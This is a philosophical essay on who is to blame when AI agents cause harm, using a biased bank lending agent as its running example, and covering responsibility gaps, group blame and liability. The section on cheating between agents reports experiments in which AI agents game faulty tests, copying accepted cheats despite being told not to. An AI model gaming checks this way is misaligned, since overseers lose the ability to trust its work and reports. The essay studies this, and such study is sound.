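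Gogoshin nevertheless argues that some robots could be responsible. On this account, the capacity to follow moral rules reliably should be enough, because people judge each other mostly by behaviour and rarely know anyone's real motives. But Gogoshin also holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack this capacity. By the same standard, oddly, the loan agent would be exempt from responsibility if it kept treating applicants unfairly. The account therefore best fits machines that almost never do anything we would want to blame them for.

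The bank can have the agent retrained, but that looks more like repair than reform, because it would work whether or not the agent understood what was wrong. If the officer instead showed the agent its rejection rates, and it then stopped treating similar applicants differently, even in kinds of application that nobody had mentioned, that would at least look like a response to a reason.

Robert Sparrow objects that machines can't suffer, so we can't punish them. Courtenage answers that companies can't suffer either, yet we still punish them. But a fine usually affects a company because people in it care about the money. Erskine points out that sanctions against a state can harm its innocent citizens, whereas a synthetic agent has no members to harm. Other people might still be harmed, for example if someone dismantles a robot that cares for an elderly person.

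Onlookers may also respond as if the machine could suffer. Erskine describes a test of a many-legged robot that cleared landmines by stepping on them. It lost one leg after another and was dragging itself forward on the last one when the colonel in charge stopped the test, calling it inhumane. The colonel's reaction is understandable, but it is not evidence that the robot could deserve punishment.

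### Partial moral agency

Children acquire moral understanding gradually, and we blame a ten-year-old less than an adult for the same lie. Gogoshin likewise treats moral agency as a matter of degree and places the threshold for responsibility below full moral autonomy. On this view, an AI system might deserve a little blame without deserving as much as a person would.

Daniel Tigard, whose view Gogoshin summarises, instead distinguishes kinds of responsibility. Following David Shoemaker, he separates acts that reveal an agent's character, acts that show its regard for others, and acts that express its judgements about reasons. An AI agent with no regard for anyone might still be responsible in one of the other ways. We could perhaps criticise the loan agent's settled dispositions by calling its drafts biased, without resenting it for a lack of concern. But this criticism is quite different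 from the blame an applicant might direct at the manager.

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that robots can't be even partly responsible for an outcome, because they can't be moral agents. Others hold that a machine can be partly responsible because it influences what people do, even if it isn't a full moral agent. Hakli and Mäkelä seem right that influence alone isn't enough, since a misleading road sign influences drivers but doesn't deserve blame for a crash. But a machine that has some moral understanding could still be partly to blame, unless their argument from history succeeds.

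Such understanding might also vary between situations. Libert and colleagues found that a model's success in one scenario did not predict its competence in another, so it could be reasonable to consider blaming an agent for a chemical leak but not for its decisions about loans. Blaming the loan agent even partly for the two hundred refusals would therefore require evidence that it could recognise unfairness in lending and change its drafts in response.

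## Whether a mixed group can be blamed as a group

Suppose there is no such evidence, and the loan agent is not a moral agent. The bank might still be to blame for the two hundred refusals, since many philosophers think an organisation can deserve blame for something even if no individual in it deserves much. They developed this idea for organisations whose members are all people. In a mixed group agent, some members can't respond to moral reasons, and philosophers disagree about whether we can still blame the group.

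### The case against hybrid agents

Hakli and Mäkelä use the term "hybrid agent" for an agent made up of humans and machines. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, they argue that no such agent could be fit to be held responsible.

Their claim that a robot can't be even partly responsible for an outcome extends to the group only with a further premise. One possible premise is that a group can be responsible only if every member can bear some of the responsibility. This is too strict even for human groups, though it has some appeal because someone who says "we are to blame" usually implies that nobody in the group is entirely innocent. A family butcher's shop can be to blame for selling rotten meat even if the owner's five-year-old, who is too young to be blamed, helps by sticking labels on the packets.

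Another view is that no group can be responsible, whoever its members are. Hakli and Mäkelä earlier described the standard view as being that adult humans are responsible moral agents, while animals, robots and human collectives are not. List notes that in their 2019 paper they argue against responsible collectives as well as responsible robots. On this view, AI members make no difference, because we couldn't blame a bank even if all its staff were human. Mäkelä has also defended responsible groups, together with Tuomela, but that defence relied on the members being morally sensitive humans.

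### Three arguments for shared responsibility

Hakli and Mäkelä identify three kinds of argument for shared responsibility between humans and machines. They consider all three invalid, meaning that the conclusion doesn't follow even if the defenders' claims about machines are true.

Autonomy, control and intelligence come in degrees. According to the argument from gradual properties, a machine with a fair amount of each therefore seems to deserve a corresponding amount of responsibility. But something can depend on a gradual property and still begin only at a threshold, as water warms by degrees but boils only at a certain temperature. Telakivi and colleagues, including Hakli and Mäkelä, point out that even philosophers who think the capacities for moral agency come in degrees generally place such a threshold on responsibility.

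A defender of group blame can accept the threshold but apply it to the group as a whole. The group might meet it even if no member does alone, for example when an officer understands fairness but lacks the approval figures, and an AI system has the figures but doesn't understand fairness.

The argument from responsibility gaps starts with the people who build and use learning systems. They often can't predict what those systems will do, so they seem to lack the knowledge and control that blame requires. One response, which Isaac Taylor assessed at Stockholm University's *Higher Seminar in Practical Philosophy* (2022), is that a group of people might be responsible even if no individual is. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that no collection of humans has the missing knowledge and control either. This doesn't show that the humans and the machine are responsible together, even if there is nobody else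 left to blame, because sometimes nobody is to blame. The gap is a reason to look for a responsible group, but anyone who thinks a mixed group is responsible still has to show that it meets the conditions for blame.

The argument from extended agency holds that the unit that acts is larger than a person. In *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*, Hanson draws on social theories that explain action by combinations of human and nonhuman elements. He proposes that these combinations should also bear moral responsibility, which he treats as a kind of causal responsibility. In *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, Giere replies that, even for consequentialists, being causally necessary for an outcome is not enough to make an object morally responsible for it. This seems right, as the example of the misleading road sign suggests.

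As Hakli and Mäkelä present his view, Christian Neuhäuser goes beyond causation and claims that people and machines that interact can form a collective agent that itself meets the conditions of moral agency. He also claims that the machines, as relatively autonomous parts of that agent, carry some of the responsibility. A defender can accept the first claim without the second. A bank can be rich even if its clerks are poor, and it might likewise be to blame for a refusal even if its AI agent is not. Hakli and Mäkelä's claim that robots can't be even partly responsible would then be no objection to blaming the bank.

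### Moral grasp through the human members

Storrs-Fox defends a view of this kind. He assumes that AI systems, at least for now, can't grasp moral matters, and reasons roughly as follows:

1. An agent can be to blame only if it has some grasp of moral matters. A dog that dirties the carpet may annoy us, but most people don't think it is guilty of anything.
2. A company can have this grasp through its human members, just as it builds planes through them. Boeing's staff might say that "we" were wrong to cut so many corners, and the company could act on this by hiring more experienced safety inspectors.
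3. Giving some jobs to AI agents doesn't automatically remove the company's moral grasp, because the remaining humans can still provide it.
4. However, an agent is to blame for a particular act only if it could have brought its moral grasp to bear on that act.
5. A mixed group can do this only if humans play an appropriate role in bringing the act about.

A mixed group can therefore be a moral agent and still not be to blame for much of what it does.

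The claim that a company understands moral matters through its staff is controversial even without AI. In *The collective fallacy*, Hedahl (2013) argues that a group of moral agents can act intentionally as a group without the group itself being a moral agent with respect to that act. This could happen with the lending panel, because its officers had no way to vote on fairness. Boeing is different if its staff's moral judgements can change what the company does.

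In *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, Collins supports the idea that groups get from their members what blameworthiness requires. But Collins argues that the best case for blaming groups also casts doubt on the usual view that groups have no moral rights. People who blame Boeing may therefore have to accept that Boeing can be wronged.

Ferreira (2020), in *Technology-Mediated Communication As Co-Production Between Humans and Machines*, is more optimistic about mixed groups and uses conditions from an earlier book by Collins. The group needs a procedure that can reliably produce consistent decisions about its goals and its members' roles, partly on moral grounds. Agents must fill all of these roles, influence the decisions, commit to following them, and receive enough information to do so. Ferreira argues that people who write something with the help of an algorithm can meet these conditions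 as a group, and that we should assess what the whole group can do without needing to settle how intelligent the algorithm is.

Ferreira illustrates this with a mock news report by GPT-2, an early language model, about unicorns with four horns. GPT-2 did not understand what the word "unicorn" refers to, but any competent English speaker would notice the mistake, so a group that includes such a speaker can produce a sensible report.

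It is hard to see how an algorithm could commit itself to the group's decisions. Ferreira's alternative avoids this problem by counting the algorithm among the group's material resources. On either version, though, the group does better than the model only if someone reads the text and can change it. This requirement is close to Storrs-Fox's condition that the group must be able to apply its moral grasp to the particular act.

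Storrs-Fox's 2024 essay leaves open exactly which roles humans must fill, a detail that matters in cases like the loan team. The agenda for the July 2025 workshop at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI lists his talk "Can a Mixed Human-AI Group Agent be Blameworthy?", and his website lists a paper on group agency and AI as under review.

### Three versions of the loan team

The officer and her AI agent are not a group agent by themselves, so the group to consider is the bank, with the AI agent as one of its members. In each version, the bank wrongly refuses the same two hundred applicants.

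**Humans set policy only.** A board of directors writes the lending rules, and AI agents decide every application without human review. If the rules excluded the protected group, the bank would plainly be to blame, because the directors could have recognised the unfairness when they chose the rules. But suppose the rules were fair and the bias came from the agents' training. Then no human had any part in the refusals after the board approved the agents. Under Storrs-Fox's condition, the bank does not seem directly to blame for the refusals, although it may be to blame for letting the agents work unsupervised.

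The board of an ordinary bank doesn't see individual refusals either. But a clerk does, and she could object if she noticed that she was turning away good applicants. If AI agents replace all the clerks, nobody who handles the applications can object.

Suppose that the manager has the officer review all two hundred refusals at ten seconds per file, which takes just over half an hour. Ten seconds is barely enough to read the applicant's name and the proposed decision, so having a human involved in every refusal may be less of an improvement than it looks. An unfair refusal may also look reasonable until someone compares it with the decisions on similar applicants, so even an hour per file might not be enough if the officer can't make that comparison.

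Her signature therefore does little to help the bank apply its moral understanding to the refusals. But the manager had plenty of time to think before setting the pace, and the bank may be to blame for that decision.

**Humans can stop and change the process.** Nobody signs individual decisions, but compliance staff receive a weekly report that compares approval rates for similar applicants from different groups. They can halt the agent, reopen its decisions and have the developer retrain it. Suppose that the bank refuses the two hundred applicants over five weeks, forty each week, and the staff understand the first report but do nothing. The bank is to blame for the last 160 refusals, because people in it saw the problem and had the authority to prevent them. It is also to blame for leaving the first forty uncorrected, but it is to blame for making those forty only if it should have expected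 the problem, for example because it had the developer's appendix.

The compliance staff should count as playing an appropriate role in bringing about the refusals, though someone could object that they only let the agent carry on. It is their job to stop the agent when something goes wrong, and their decision to keep it running helps to cause each later refusal. If they do play such a role, the bank in which nobody signs anything is more clearly to blame for its refusals than the bank in which an officer signs them all.

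A bank might still try to avoid blame by removing everyone who could interfere. De Haan (2022) points out in *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity* that collective moral agents can cause their own moral incapacity, and that an incapacitated agent is exempt from responsibility. The bank would then be rather like the drunk driver. It could still make moral judgments when it decided to remove the reviewers, so it may be to blame for that decision. Whether it is also indirectly to blame for the refusals that followed depends on whether we can trace blame for them back to that decision.

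Storrs-Fox urges regulators and corporate leaders to ensure that mixed groups have humans in the right places. He also thinks we will often have reason to require that AI agents act, as far as possible, only as members of mixed groups, so that there is a group to hold responsible for what they do. Membership alone wouldn't achieve this by his own condition, since the agents in the first version are already members of the bank.

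### Blaming the human members instead

Blaming the human members as a group of their own, instead of the whole mixed group, would require them to form a group agent, and they may not. Storrs-Fox makes this point by comparing them with a company's left-handed employees, who probably don't form one. The bank's officer, compliance analyst and pricing manager would be in much the same position if they were its only human staff and dealt with AI agents all day but never with each other.

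The comparison works less well for a board of directors. Directors meet, debate and vote, so they may well form a group agent. Storrs-Fox claims only that many possible mixed groups contain no human group that is itself an agent. We can blame the board for approving the AI agents without proper checks. But a rejected applicant may also want to blame the bank for refusing the loan, which the board didn't do by itself.

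We could also blame the humans together without treating them as a group agent, as Björnsson does with the three parents on the beach. Those parents could have launched the lifeboat by walking over to it together. But the bank's scattered staff could stop the AI agents only through the bank's procedures. If those procedures don't connect them, the staff may have been unable to do anything together.

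### Whether individuals escape

Guilty people might welcome the idea that the group is to blame. Storrs-Fox discusses the infected blood scandal, in which Britain's National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known, significant risk. An official inquiry later found that the state had covered this up. Storrs-Fox thinks many of those involved deserve blame for what they did. But some made only a small contribution, were under pressure or didn't fully understand the situation, so each individual's blame may be slight compared with the harm. He argues that only the state is fully to blame for the catastrophe.

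On this view, the group is to blame in addition to the individuals. People can still misuse group blame to avoid looking into who was individually to blame. The prime minister and the head of the health service in England apologised on behalf of their organisations, which is a common way to acknowledge a group's blame. A bank could likewise apologise and compensate the rejected applicants without ever asking who had set the quota.

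Storrs-Fox's condition offers some protection against this. A mixed group is directly to blame for an act only if people in it were in a position to apply moral understanding to that act. Anyone who blames the bank should therefore be able to identify those positions, and can then ask what the people in them did. In the version with weekly reports, the compliance staff held those positions. They may have an excuse, for example if a manager threatened to dismiss anyone who halted the agent, but the manager would then have to answer for that threat.

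### One person with an AI aid

Sometimes a person and an AI system may not be a group. Telakivi and colleagues distinguish a collective agent, which has a person and a machine as separate members, from an extended agent, which is one person whose thinking partly depends on a machine. One of their examples is a taxi driver who always follows her navigation app and could hardly find her way without it. The app isn't autonomous, so her driving isn't something she and the app do together.

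The person then has no second member to share the blame with, but the aid can change how much blame they deserve. Telakivi and colleagues assume that a moral agent must be able to choose freely, to deliberate about what it ought to do in light of moral reasons, and to act on that deliberation. They argue that an AI aid can provide any of these abilities or take it away. In their example, Riku can't read other people's emotions, so he often fails to notice that he has upset someone. He starts wearing a helmet that detects emotions from faces, movements and tone of voice. Once he has learned to use it, he becomes responsible for his behavior in situations where he previously wasn't.

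Another character, Reko, uses an app that plans his day and suggests what to write to people. Eventually his choices come from the app rather than from him, and Telakivi and colleagues conclude that the app has undermined his status as a moral agent.

The loan agent is probably too independent to be an extension of the officer, since it works through whole applications by itself. But suppose the bank also gives her a simple program that flags any refusal inconsistent with decisions on similar applicants. If she keeps signing flagged refusals, she is more to blame than before, because she can't claim that she couldn't see the pattern.

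An aid can also weaken the skills it replaces. An officer who has relied on a scoring program for years may no longer be able to assess an application without it. Telakivi and colleagues think our judgment of someone in a position like Reko's should depend on whether they chose to use the device and knew the risks. They add that people may find it hard to give up such devices, or to avoid them once everyone else uses them.

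They also suggest drawing the agent's boundary differently in the two kinds of case. Riku and his helmet together make up a moral agent, but Reko is a moral agent whom the technology is suppressing. They reason that whatever gives an agent its moral capacities belongs to that agent. This has odd results when a device first helps and then harms. Another character, Jari, buys a memory enhancer that works well until it starts giving him vivid images of events that never happened. On their view, the device would stop being part of Jari as soon as it malfunctioned.

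We may be able to decide how much to blame Jari without settling where he ends and the device begins. We can ask what he could know and control while using it, whether he had any warning that it might mislead him, and whether he could have stopped using it. The loan officer may answer the last question by saying that she would have lost her job if she had stopped.

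## Whether AI members can leave harms for which no one is to blame

Almost everyone in the loan case has done something questionable. The developer buried its test results, the manager set an impossible pace, and the officer signed files she hadn't read. Suppose instead that a careful bank buys an agent from a careful developer. The developer tests for bias against every legally protected group and publishes the results. Officers have fifteen minutes for each file, and compliance staff compare the groups' approval rates every month. The agent has still learned to treat a change in an employer's name as a sign of an insecure job, and it turns down forty good applicants whose employers have recently merged. Each refusal looks reasonable by itself, and nobody had thought to test how the agent handles a change in an employer's name.

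Some philosophers think that cases like the forty refusals leave a responsibility gap, in which blame is fitting but no human can rightly be blamed. Others deny that such gaps exist.

### Matthias's argument

The best-known argument for the gap comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias treats an operating manual as a way for a manufacturer to hand over control. The manual specifies what the device will do in normal use, so the operator can predict it and becomes responsible for how they use it. If I burn down my house with a candle, that is my fault, but if the candle explodes, it is the manufacturer's. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that learns. The argument is roughly this:

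1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns on the job changes the rules it acts on, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict everything it will do.
3. So nobody has enough control over some of its actions.
4. So it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for those actions.
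5. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
6. So society faces a responsibility gap.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. Another is a robot pet that learns to save its battery by galloping, and runs into a small child. Matthias argues that such errors aren't ordinary product flaws, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

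Manufacturers often know roughly how often their machines will go wrong. If a company knows that one robot pet in a thousand will injure a child, that is highly relevant to whether it should sell them. Matthias dismisses such knowledge too quickly, on the grounds that a statistic is no guarantee against errors. List accepts that AI can create responsibility gaps, but denies that unpredictability alone absolves manufacturers and operators.

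Another of Matthias's examples raises a problem for the argument. A NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control, through a sandstorm and with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost, as it does with other accidents. He would then need to explain why there is a responsibility gap, and not just another accident, when a vehicle that steers itself falls into the same hole.

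### Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons

The gap seems more disturbing when the harm is a war crime. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face charges.

Sparrow considers blaming the people who designed or programmed an autonomous weapon, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine itself, and rejects all three. As a weapon becomes more autonomous, its designers and the officer have less control over what it does, and nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow holds that a war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Matthias, by contrast, assumes that we will keep using learning machines despite the responsibility gap.

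The premise about just war doesn't obviously apply to banks. We let people run lifts, drive lorries and lend money, although we know some of the resulting harm will be nobody's fault. So even if no one was to blame for the forty refusals, it wouldn't follow that the bank should have kept its human clerks.

### When every member has an excuse

Philosophers were puzzled by harms for which no one seems blameworthy long before they worried about learning machines. When many people contribute to a harm, as with the Therac-25, it can seem that none of them should be held responsible. In 1979, an Air New Zealand plane crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing everyone on board. The pilot would almost certainly have avoided the mountain if someone had told him about a change to the autopilot's route. Some philosophers cite the crash as a case in which the airline might be guilty although no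 individual seems responsible.

David Copp uses such cases to argue that groups can be agents. According to *The argument from normative autonomy for collective agents*, Copp holds that we are sometimes right to blame a group when it would be a mistake to blame any of its members, and that this is possible only if the group is an agent over and above them. In Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's account, Copp first supposes that the group is not a moral agent and that every member has an excuse or a justification. It would follow that nobody is to blame, which seems implausible, so Copp rejects the supposition about the group.

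The same reasoning would make the loan agent a moral agent whenever all the humans had excuses. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest that people resist this conclusion because they already find moral agency less plausible in machines than in groups. If so, the argument depends on what we already believed about groups, and the lack of anyone to blame adds little support. They also object that a group might respond only to its own interests and never to moral reasons. Wanting to blame such a group can't make it a moral agent.

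### An accident, or someone's indirect fault

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that there are any responsibility gaps, partly because they think the idea contradicts itself. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it to someone. Nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, so it must be possible to attribute the blame, and there can't be a gap.

This argument needs the further assumption that the machine can't be blamed. Otherwise blame could be fitting even though no human can be blamed, because it could go to the machine. Even with that assumption, the argument shows only that we have to give up one of the two claims about the careful bank, without showing which one.

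Their other argument is more helpful. They suggest that when a harm seems to leave a responsibility gap, people have usually overlooked one of two possibilities. The first is that blame isn't fitting, because the harm was an accident or the agent has an excuse or exemption. The second is that someone is indirectly to blame, which is easy to miss because that person may have been nowhere near the harm.

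In one of Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's examples, the safety officers and managers of an industrial plant fail to put a safety measure in place, and a machine breaks and injures a worker. The staff who run the plant day to day have an excuse, since checking those measures was not their job. The managers and safety officers have no excuse, so they are indirectly to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call people in this position "enablers". For an AI system, the enablers include its designers, manufacturers and regulators. People who set up an AI system to do something wrong, hoping to escape blame, are also indirectly to blame because they set it up.

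Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that responsibility gaps also seem real because we imagine a human being in the machine's place. Sparrow does this when he points out that a human would face charges for bombing the soldiers. List does too when he worries that the humans' total responsibility may be less than a person would have borne for the same act. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a young child is a better comparison, because young children aren't moral agents either. If a toddler breaks a vase, we may ask whether a parent should have been watching. If the answer is no, we don't conclude that there is a responsibility gap.

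They do think something is wrong in many of these cases, but they call it a control gap. An agent has a control gap if it is less responsive to moral reasons than it ought to be. A machine that can't respond to such reasons has one if it doesn't behave enough as though it could. A drunk driver has a control gap, but a sober driver who has an accident because the sun dazzles her may not, since she poses only the ordinary risk we accept from drivers. In general, an agent has a control gap when it exposes others to a risk that is morally unacceptable for an agent of its kind. We might accept less risk from machines than from people.

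Enablers therefore have a duty to prevent or close control gaps, even before anyone is harmed. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to do it, which we can apply to a lending agent:

- Engineers could make the agent a moral agent, if they knew how.
- The bank could give its staff enough understanding of the agent, and enough power over it, to correct its decisions.
- The developer could add safety barriers, such as a limit on how many applicants the agent can refuse before it has to stop.
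- Regulators could restrict the kinds of loan it decides.

The developer in the original loan case knew its agent was biased, and so was failing in this duty before the bank received any applications.

### A harm that nobody foresaw

The case of the careful bank is a harder test. On Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's view, the forty refusals were an accident if the agent posed an acceptable risk, but if the risk was unacceptable, someone should have reduced it.

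Nobody foresaw that the agent would penalise applicants whose employers had merged, but everyone involved could have known that systems trained on data pick up faults nobody thought to look for. This general knowledge plausibly obliges the developer and the bank to prepare for unknown faults. It is probably not enough for blame, because they would then be to blame for every fault that came to light, however careful they had been. To prepare, the bank could begin with a few hundred applications, have someone reassess a random sample of refusals, and give applicants an easy way to appeal. If it did all this and the forty refusals still happened, they look like an accident.

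If the bank had decided that appeals were too expensive, whoever made that decision may be indirectly to blame. Vargas's worry about tracing applies again, since that person could foresee wrongful refusals but not refusals based on mergers. Whether they are to blame depends on how specifically they had to foresee the harm.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go too far when they say that if an artificial agent has a control gap, its enablers must have failed in their duty. An agent could be dangerous even though the best available evidence showed that it was safe. It would then have a control gap, even though everyone had done all that we could reasonably have asked of them. This doesn't bring back the responsibility gap, because blame wouldn't be fitting.

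Blaming the bank as a group doesn't work either. Storrs-Fox's condition requires that the bank's people had a way to apply their moral understanding to the refusals, but they couldn't see the pattern. So if the loan agent isn't a moral agent and the bank took sensible precautions, it seems that nobody is to blame.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A developer can test an agent carefully and still miss faults that appear only when it works with others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments on whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another. Most used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

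Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with a faulty test that always rejected correct code. Vaid told the agents not to trick the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

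In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed the cheat without a label, compared with 82% when it was labelled as accepted.

Matthias thought that machines would become unpredictable because they keep learning in use. Nobody retrained the agents in these experiments, yet the same model behaved very differently depending on what it read. A developer that tested the model only by itself would have had good evidence that it rarely cheats, but would have badly underestimated how often it cheats in teams.

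Several human choices contributed to the cheating, which counts against calling this a responsibility gap. Much of the cheating began with one sentence in the team instructions, saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents with an empty record and no such sentence, only 4 of 68 did. In a real company, somebody would have to write those instructions, decide what the automatic check accepts, and choose the model. The choice of model matters a lot, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

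A deployer might have an excuse if it built such a team before anyone had studied the problem, but its excuse is much weaker if it builds one now without testing the agents together. Still, the experiments don't show how often this would happen in a bank. All the tasks were programming problems, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and nobody was harmed.

### Too few people to blame, or too many?

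In *Uncovering the gap* (2025), Llorca Albareda argues that the responsibility gap in AI reduces to older problems. Depending on what kind of agency we think AI has, the gap is either a case of many hands or a question about whether collectives can be responsible. Vaid's teams fit the first description quite well if we imagine a company where one person wrote the faulty test, another wrote the instructions and a third chose the model. The careful bank fits neither description, because there are no small faults to add up, and treating the bank as a collective agent doesn't give it information that no part of it had.

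Constantinescu and Kaptein (2025) argue that responsibility gaps differ by level within organisations that use language models. In a bank, for instance, an officer may lack the approval figures, while a director has them but never sees an application. They would have different excuses, and the bank would need different measures to prevent each one.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener takes nearly the opposite view from Matthias, arguing that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. By responsibility he means answerability, not blameworthiness. People are answerable when others can properly ask them to explain and justify what they did. Kiener thinks people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong.

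Kiener's main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. Kiener explains this with an idea from John Gardner. If I have a reason to take my children to the beach today but can't, it becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow. Likewise, a driver who has failed to avoid an accident should do the next best thing, which includes answering to the parents.

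AI systems put more people in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's cases, Carol designs a self-driving car that speeds up when the road looks clear, and its sensors sometimes mistake a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car crashes only because the sensor error and the poor grip occur together, so Carol and Dan are both answerable. A real case would also involve testers, regulators and interface designers. Kiener thinks this creates a dilemma, because holding everyone answerable is impractical, but picking out only a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

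The dilemma seems less serious for the careful bank, where perhaps a dozen people would have to explain themselves. An abundance of answerable people doesn't refute Matthias if he is talking about blame, since all of them could be blameless. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for harms, it is unclear why we would also need blame, unless their answers reveal that someone was at fault. That may be too optimistic about war crimes, but it fits the case of the forty applicants quite well. They can reasonably want to know why they were refused, and to hear from the people involved, even if those people did nothing wrong.

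### What to do when blame runs out

Kiener and David Enoch argue that people can make themselves responsible for a harm by declaring that they are. Critics could object that a declaration can't create responsibility where there was none. Kiener answers that the person was already answerable, and that by stepping forward they allow others to single them out without injustice. The bank's chief executive could take responsibility for the forty refusals in this way, for example by meeting the applicants and explaining what went wrong.

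In reply to Sparrow, Champagne and Tonkens similarly propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous military robots do. A general who did this could promise to explain, apologise and resign if a robot bombed surrendering soldiers. But she couldn't make herself blameworthy for a bombing she couldn't have foreseen or prevented, any more than a father can become guilty of his son's burglary by offering to go to prison for it.

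When nobody seems responsible, Gong (2025) would assign responsibility, whether or not anyone volunteers for it, primarily to people who voluntarily did something that made the situation uncontrolled and who expected to benefit personally from it. In the original loan case, this might be the manager, if he hoped for a bonus when he set the quota. Gong claims that every responsibility gap contains at least one such person. This is doubtful, because a charity could deploy an agent without anyone expecting a personal benefit. At the careful bank, Gong's approach could also assign responsibility to executives who took every reasonable precaution. It would be unfair to blame them, though it may be fair to make them pay for the harm.

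The remaining proposals concern liability and don't depend on fault. List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or human legal representatives have accepted full responsibility in advance. Money or insurance would back the arrangement so that victims are compensated. For systems that can't be responsible agents, List suggests strict liability for their owners or operators. Strict liability would give the careful bank a reason to look harder for hidden defects.

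Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that transferring responsibility doesn't address the lack of control. The transfer alone doesn't, since a bank can insure a dangerous agent and keep using it. Liability makes agents safer only if paying for the harm costs more than preventing it. Legislation has been slow, and according to AIhub, a proposed EU directive on AI liability has been withdrawn.

Liability is harder to arrange if an AI agent has no owner. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and harms someone years after its owner's death. They propose giving such agents a limited legal personhood. They see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an agent could be subject to sanctions without having a right to vote. They base this on maritime law, under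 which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage if its owners don't come forward. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's money or shut down its software.

Nobody thinks the ship is to blame, and limited personhood wouldn't make an AI agent blameworthy either. It would only give victims something to sue. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for any damage they cause. This could leave loan applicants worse off. The bank is already a legal person with plenty of money, and if its lending agent became one too, the bank might argue that applicants should sue the agent, which has no money. A ship can be auctioned to compensate victims, but an AI agent may be just one copy of a program that its developer can run again the next day, so seizing it might raise little money. If legislators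 do create such persons, they could limit the status to agents with no identifiable owner and require each agent to hold enough money to cover the harm it might do.

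## What developers, deployers and operators can each be blamed for

A harm is nobody's fault only if everyone involved took a lot of care, and the original loan team took very little. The developer, the manager and the officer can each blame the other two. To judge their excuses, we need to know what each party controlled and what it knew or should have found out.

| Party | What it controls | What it should find out | Usual excuse |
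|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, testing, warnings, and which uses it sells the system for | How the system fails and how buyers are likely to use it | Nobody could have predicted this, or the buyer made the decision |
| Deployer | The task, the workload, checks on results, and the off switch | Whether the system suits the task and how it performs there | The vendor tested it, or a person signs every decision |
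| Operator | Instructions, review, and reporting of problems | What the output says, and whether she can really check it | She followed the workflow |

One party's fault doesn't cancel another's. A garage that fits faulty brakes is still to blame for them if the driver was also speeding.

### Meaningful human control

Organisations often defend an AI system by saying that a human is "in the loop". Critics of autonomous weapons found this too weak, and the idea of meaningful human control came out of that debate. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists some reasons why an operator may have little control: the operator may see only part of the situation, has to decide quickly, and tends to accept whatever the machine proposes. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that some systems work at a pace and scale far beyond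 what any human supervisor can follow.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, base a more demanding account on work about free will, including Fischer and Ravizza's. It has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** we can trace what the system does back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands the system and their own role in it.

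*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains an account in which control depends mainly on whether a system's behaviour tracks (changes with) its controllers' reasons, and less on whether they operate it directly. A self-driving car that slows down near a school meets this condition better than a car whose driver holds a steering wheel that no longer turns.

The loan agent tracks some of the bank's reasons but not others. It drafts quickly, as the manager wants, but its drafts don't respond to the reason for treating similar applicants alike. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study with physicians, points out that anyone who applies the tracking condition has to decide whose moral reasons count, and which ones. The condition concerns relevant moral reasons, so fairness should count even if a bank cared only about defaults and was satisfied with the agent.

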